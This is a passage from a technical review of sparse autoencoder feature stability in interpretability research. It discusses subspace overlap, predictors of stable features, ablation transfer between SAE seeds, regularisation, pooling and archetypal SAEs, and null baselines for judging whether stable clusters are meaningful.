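Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by measuring the *effective rank* of each set of decoder directions, which is roughly the number of dimensions they fill. If $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the singular values of the matrix of directions and $q_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$, the effective rank is

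$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\Big) .$$

It equals $r$ when the directions spread evenly over $r$ dimensions. The following values are for sets of equal size in GPT-2's 768-dimensional space.

| How often the features reappear | Effective rank / 768 | Effective rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most 1% of SAEs | 0.59 | 451 |
| At most 5% | 0.65 | 498 |
| At least 95% | 0.81 | 621 |
| At least 99% | 0.80 | 617 |

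The unstable features also spanned largely the same subspace in every SAE. The leading directions from one SAE's unstable features captured nearly as much of another SAE's unstable features as that SAE's own leading directions did. A classifier trained on one SAE to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions worked about equally well on another.

However, 451 dimensions is more than half the space. A random direction would have about 59% of its squared length in a subspace of that size, so some of the overlap is unavoidable. The result is good evidence that unstable features are not scattered at random, but it does not identify a small, interpretable group that reappears.

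In a synthetic test with smaller subspaces, Gerasimov and colleagues created 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 80 with unrestricted directions and 20 that lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. Across SAEs trained from different initializations, the 80 unrestricted features reappeared almost every time, while those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The features learned for the plane still spanned similar subspaces across SAEs, overlapping more than random subspaces would.

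Rotation within the plane cannot fully explain the 25%. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45.6°, so any direction in a plane would match at least one of four evenly spaced directions in it. The SAEs must have learned too few directions in the plane, spaced them unevenly, or mixed in components from outside it. In a subspace with many dimensions, though, rotation alone could prevent most matches.

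In either case, a group can be reproducible when its members are not. To test this, a researcher can compare the subspaces of two groups directly. If the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two $r$-dimensional subspaces, their overlap is

$$\frac{\|Q_A^\top Q_B\|_F^2}{r} ,$$

where the numerator is the sum of the squared entries of $Q_A^\top Q_B$. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and $r/d$ on average for random ones. For two planes in 768 dimensions, the random value is only 0.003, so even a moderate overlap would be strong evidence.

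Another way to allow for different divisions is to write each feature in one SAE as a combination of a few features in another. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) did this for *attribution graphs*, which show how features in one layer influence features in a later one. The combinations reconstructed 57% of a graph from another SAE, compared with 22% for one-to-one matching. Only 20% of the features had a good single counterpart.

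The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that broad semantic clusters may be more consistent than individual features. This is plausible, but overlap between large subspaces is not enough to show it. To test it, a researcher would have to cluster the features in each SAE separately and compare the resulting groups.

### Predicting stability from one SAE

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict feature stability from a single SAE in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, because training many SAEs takes a lot of compute. They trained three TopK SAEs, each with 8,192 features, at each of three sparsity levels on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. They called a feature stable if it had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both other SAEs at the same sparsity level.

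| Features allowed to fire | Stable after 1 billion tokens | Never fire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 64% | 0.2% |
| 128 | 56% | 1.4% |
| 256 | 3% | 69% |

Dead features explain only part of the drop at 256, since just 16% of the features that still fired were stable. The rest is probably because 256 directions can span half of the model's 512-dimensional space, so the sparsity limit leaves the SAE with many equally good ways to reconstruct an activation.

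Lim and colleagues then used a classifier to predict which features were stable, based on six statistics from a single SAE. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one, which is 0.5 for guessing. With 64 features allowed to fire, the classifier scored 0.87, compared with 0.61 for firing frequency alone. They left out features that matched in only one of the other two SAEs, which made the task easier.

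The best single predictor was *neighbour crowding*, the average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. It scored 0.82. Crowded features were more stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite because an SAE could divide a crowded region in many ways.

Crowding could have made a chance match more likely, but two checks showed that the matches were real counterparts, not just nearby directions. The first check rotated the other SAE's directions at random, which keeps them equally crowded but breaks any real correspondence. After the rotation, crowding no longer predicted which features had the closest matches. The second check found that the activations of a stable feature and its match had a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03.

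The classifier also worked on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it scored 0.77 after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics for that model, but below chance without rescaling. They trained all their SAEs on the data in the same order, which probably made matches more common.

Clustering by decoder cosine mostly groups crowded features, so these features may be more stable than average. But the groups could still change, because each group depends on all its members and the links between them.

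### Whether matched features have the same effect

Features with similar directions can fire on different inputs, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether removing a feature changes a model's output in the same way as removing its match in another SAE. The models were DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn images into vectors. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the change from removing the first feature.

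| SAEs for | Pairs that passed | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 304 of 512 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 1,057 of 1,338 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller dictionary | 70% | 1,790 of 2,016 |

The last column requires both the decoder and encoder directions to have a cosine above 0.7. Every pair that passed met this condition, but many pairs met it and still failed. In a control, Li matched features to SAEs with random decoder directions, and none of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed.

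A formula for the layer where the SAE operates helps to explain these results. Let $c$ be the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ the uncentred correlation of strengths from earlier sections, and $r$ the ratio of the second feature's overall strength to the first's. The relative error between their contributions to the activations is

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho .$$

For given $c$ and $\rho$, this error is smallest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - c^2\rho^2$. An error of at most 0.25 therefore requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of exactly 0.7 has an error of at least 0.51, even if the two features fire in exact proportion. Meeting the usual threshold of 0.7 is thus good evidence that two directions are related, but it does not mean the features are interchangeable.

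In about 99% of cases, this error at the edited layer correctly predicted whether a pair would pass the test on the output. One exception was a pair with an error of 0.18 at the edited layer and 0.45 at the output, and the disagreement persisted on new images.

Li also tried replacing a feature with a weighted combination of all the features in the other SAE, but this barely helped. For DINOv2 layer 6, the number of passing pairs rose from 304 to 345 out of 2,560. This result is compatible with the evidence for reproducible subspaces because two SAEs can span the same subspace and still have features that fire at different points in it. A combination with fixed weights can then reproduce a feature's direction but not the inputs on which it fires. The results may also differ between image and language models.

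### Weight regularisation

Several methods aim to make SAEs more consistent. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) added a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. It counted a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same feature in another SAE. In TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, the shared portion of live features rose from under 2% to about 35%.

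The penalty also killed about 90% of the features. In the SAE that Jedryszek and Crook examined most closely, only 1,699 of 16,384 survived. If 35% of those were shared, that is about 600 shared features, compared with at most about 330 without the penalty. Most of the improvement in the percentage therefore came from having fewer features. They suspect that a smaller SAE without the penalty would learn similar features, but they did not test this.

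Their unpenalised SAEs were also unusually inconsistent. Fewer than 10% of the decoder directions had a match above 0.7, while Lim and colleagues found that 64% of features were stable in the same layer of the same model. Training length might explain the difference. Of the features that Lim and colleagues classified as stable or unstable, only 15% were stable after 50 million training tokens, compared with 76% after a billion. Weight regularisation may help less when an SAE has trained for longer.

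### Pooling features from several SAEs

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs and removed any feature whose cosine similarity to one already in the pool was 0.7 or higher. They initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 features that reappeared most often, then trained it briefly on about 2 million tokens. The new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features.

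The improvement is partly built in, because the chosen features were already known to reappear. After the brief training, some features had shifted towards directions that reappeared less often. A stronger test would build two pools from separate sets of SAEs and check whether they produce the same dictionary.

Pooling can also destroy groups. In the evenly spaced ring of months, neighbouring features have a cosine similarity of 0.87, so the rule for removing duplicates would delete at least half of the features. A researcher who wants to cluster the features should use a higher threshold for duplicates, or pool the groups instead.

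### Archetypal SAEs

In 2025, Fel and colleagues proposed the *archetypal SAE*, which restricts each decoder direction to a weighted average of typical activations found by k-means. A relaxed version allows a small deviation from the average. Fel and colleagues reported that their SAEs were more consistent across runs.

Brzozowski and Chung argue that this consistency came from the starting point. In every run, the decoder directions started as the same k-means centres, so the dictionaries were identical before training. They distinguish *stability*, which is agreement at the end of training, from *stabilisation*, where runs start far apart and converge.

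To separate the effect of the starting point from that of the restriction, they trained several kinds of SAE and measured the average cosine distance, $1 - \cos\theta$, between matched decoder directions.

| SAE | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

Ordinary SAEs with a shared initialization were the most consistent, so the archetypal restriction did not cause the improvement. When both kinds were randomly initialized on Pythia-160M, the distance between ordinary SAEs fell to about 0.17 after 50 million tokens, while the distance between archetypal SAEs fell from 0.88 to only 0.35.

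Cosine similarity can also exaggerate stability if the activations have a large shared offset. In Pythia-160M, the average cosine between k-means centres was 0.36 before centring and 0.002 after. According to Brzozowski and Chung, the published code for archetypal SAEs did not centre the activations, although the paper says they were standardised.

The experiments are good evidence that a shared starting point can create apparent stability, but weaker evidence that the archetypal restriction never helps, because they cover only one set of training settings, one layer of a small language model and images of rabbits. A random average of many centres may also be a poor place to start training.

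Fel and colleagues varied the order of the data and kept the SAE's random initialization fixed, whereas most other studies do the opposite. A complete test would vary both.

### Why a stable group can still be meaningless

*Moving Past Single Metrics* (2025), which clustered short texts, treats stable groups as more likely to reflect real patterns. Stability is evidence against random noise, but a stable grouping can also reflect an irrelevant property of the data.

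Groupings can be stable because one direction dominates the data, even if the data have no clusters. Suppose a sample has 10,000 activations with no clusters, and one coordinate has a standard deviation of 50 while the other 767 each have one of 1. With $k = 2$, k-means will cut the data near the middle of the large coordinate every time. Only about 0.3% of points would change groups between the full sample and a random 80% of it, so the ARI would be about 0.99. In a perfectly round cloud, different starts would lead to cuts in unrelated directions and an ARI near 0.

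*Study-Strategy Clusters from EdNet Logs Track Engagement, Not Mastery* (2026) reports that five groups of online learners had an average ARI of 0.98 under resampling, although HDBSCAN labelled every learner as noise.

A researcher can guard against this by running the same stability test on a null baseline, such as a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance as the activations. In the example with one large coordinate, the baseline would also score 0.99, so the high ARI would not be evidence of clusters.

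A randomly initialised network is another control, because it has the same architecture but has learned nothing from text. Heap and colleagues (2025) showed that SAEs trained on such networks can also produce features that look interpretable. A random network still gives different tokens different activations, so a feature may fire on one or a few words and be easy to describe.

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated this control with GPT-2. Features from the random network could again score high on interpretability, but few of them reappeared in other SAEs. Stability therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one when interpretability scores did not.

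Even in a random network, activations could form stable clusters simply because the same tokens recur. Clustering activations from both the trained network and a random one would show which groups depend on training. If a group of parentheses appears in both, for example, its stability is weak evidence of what the trained model has learned.
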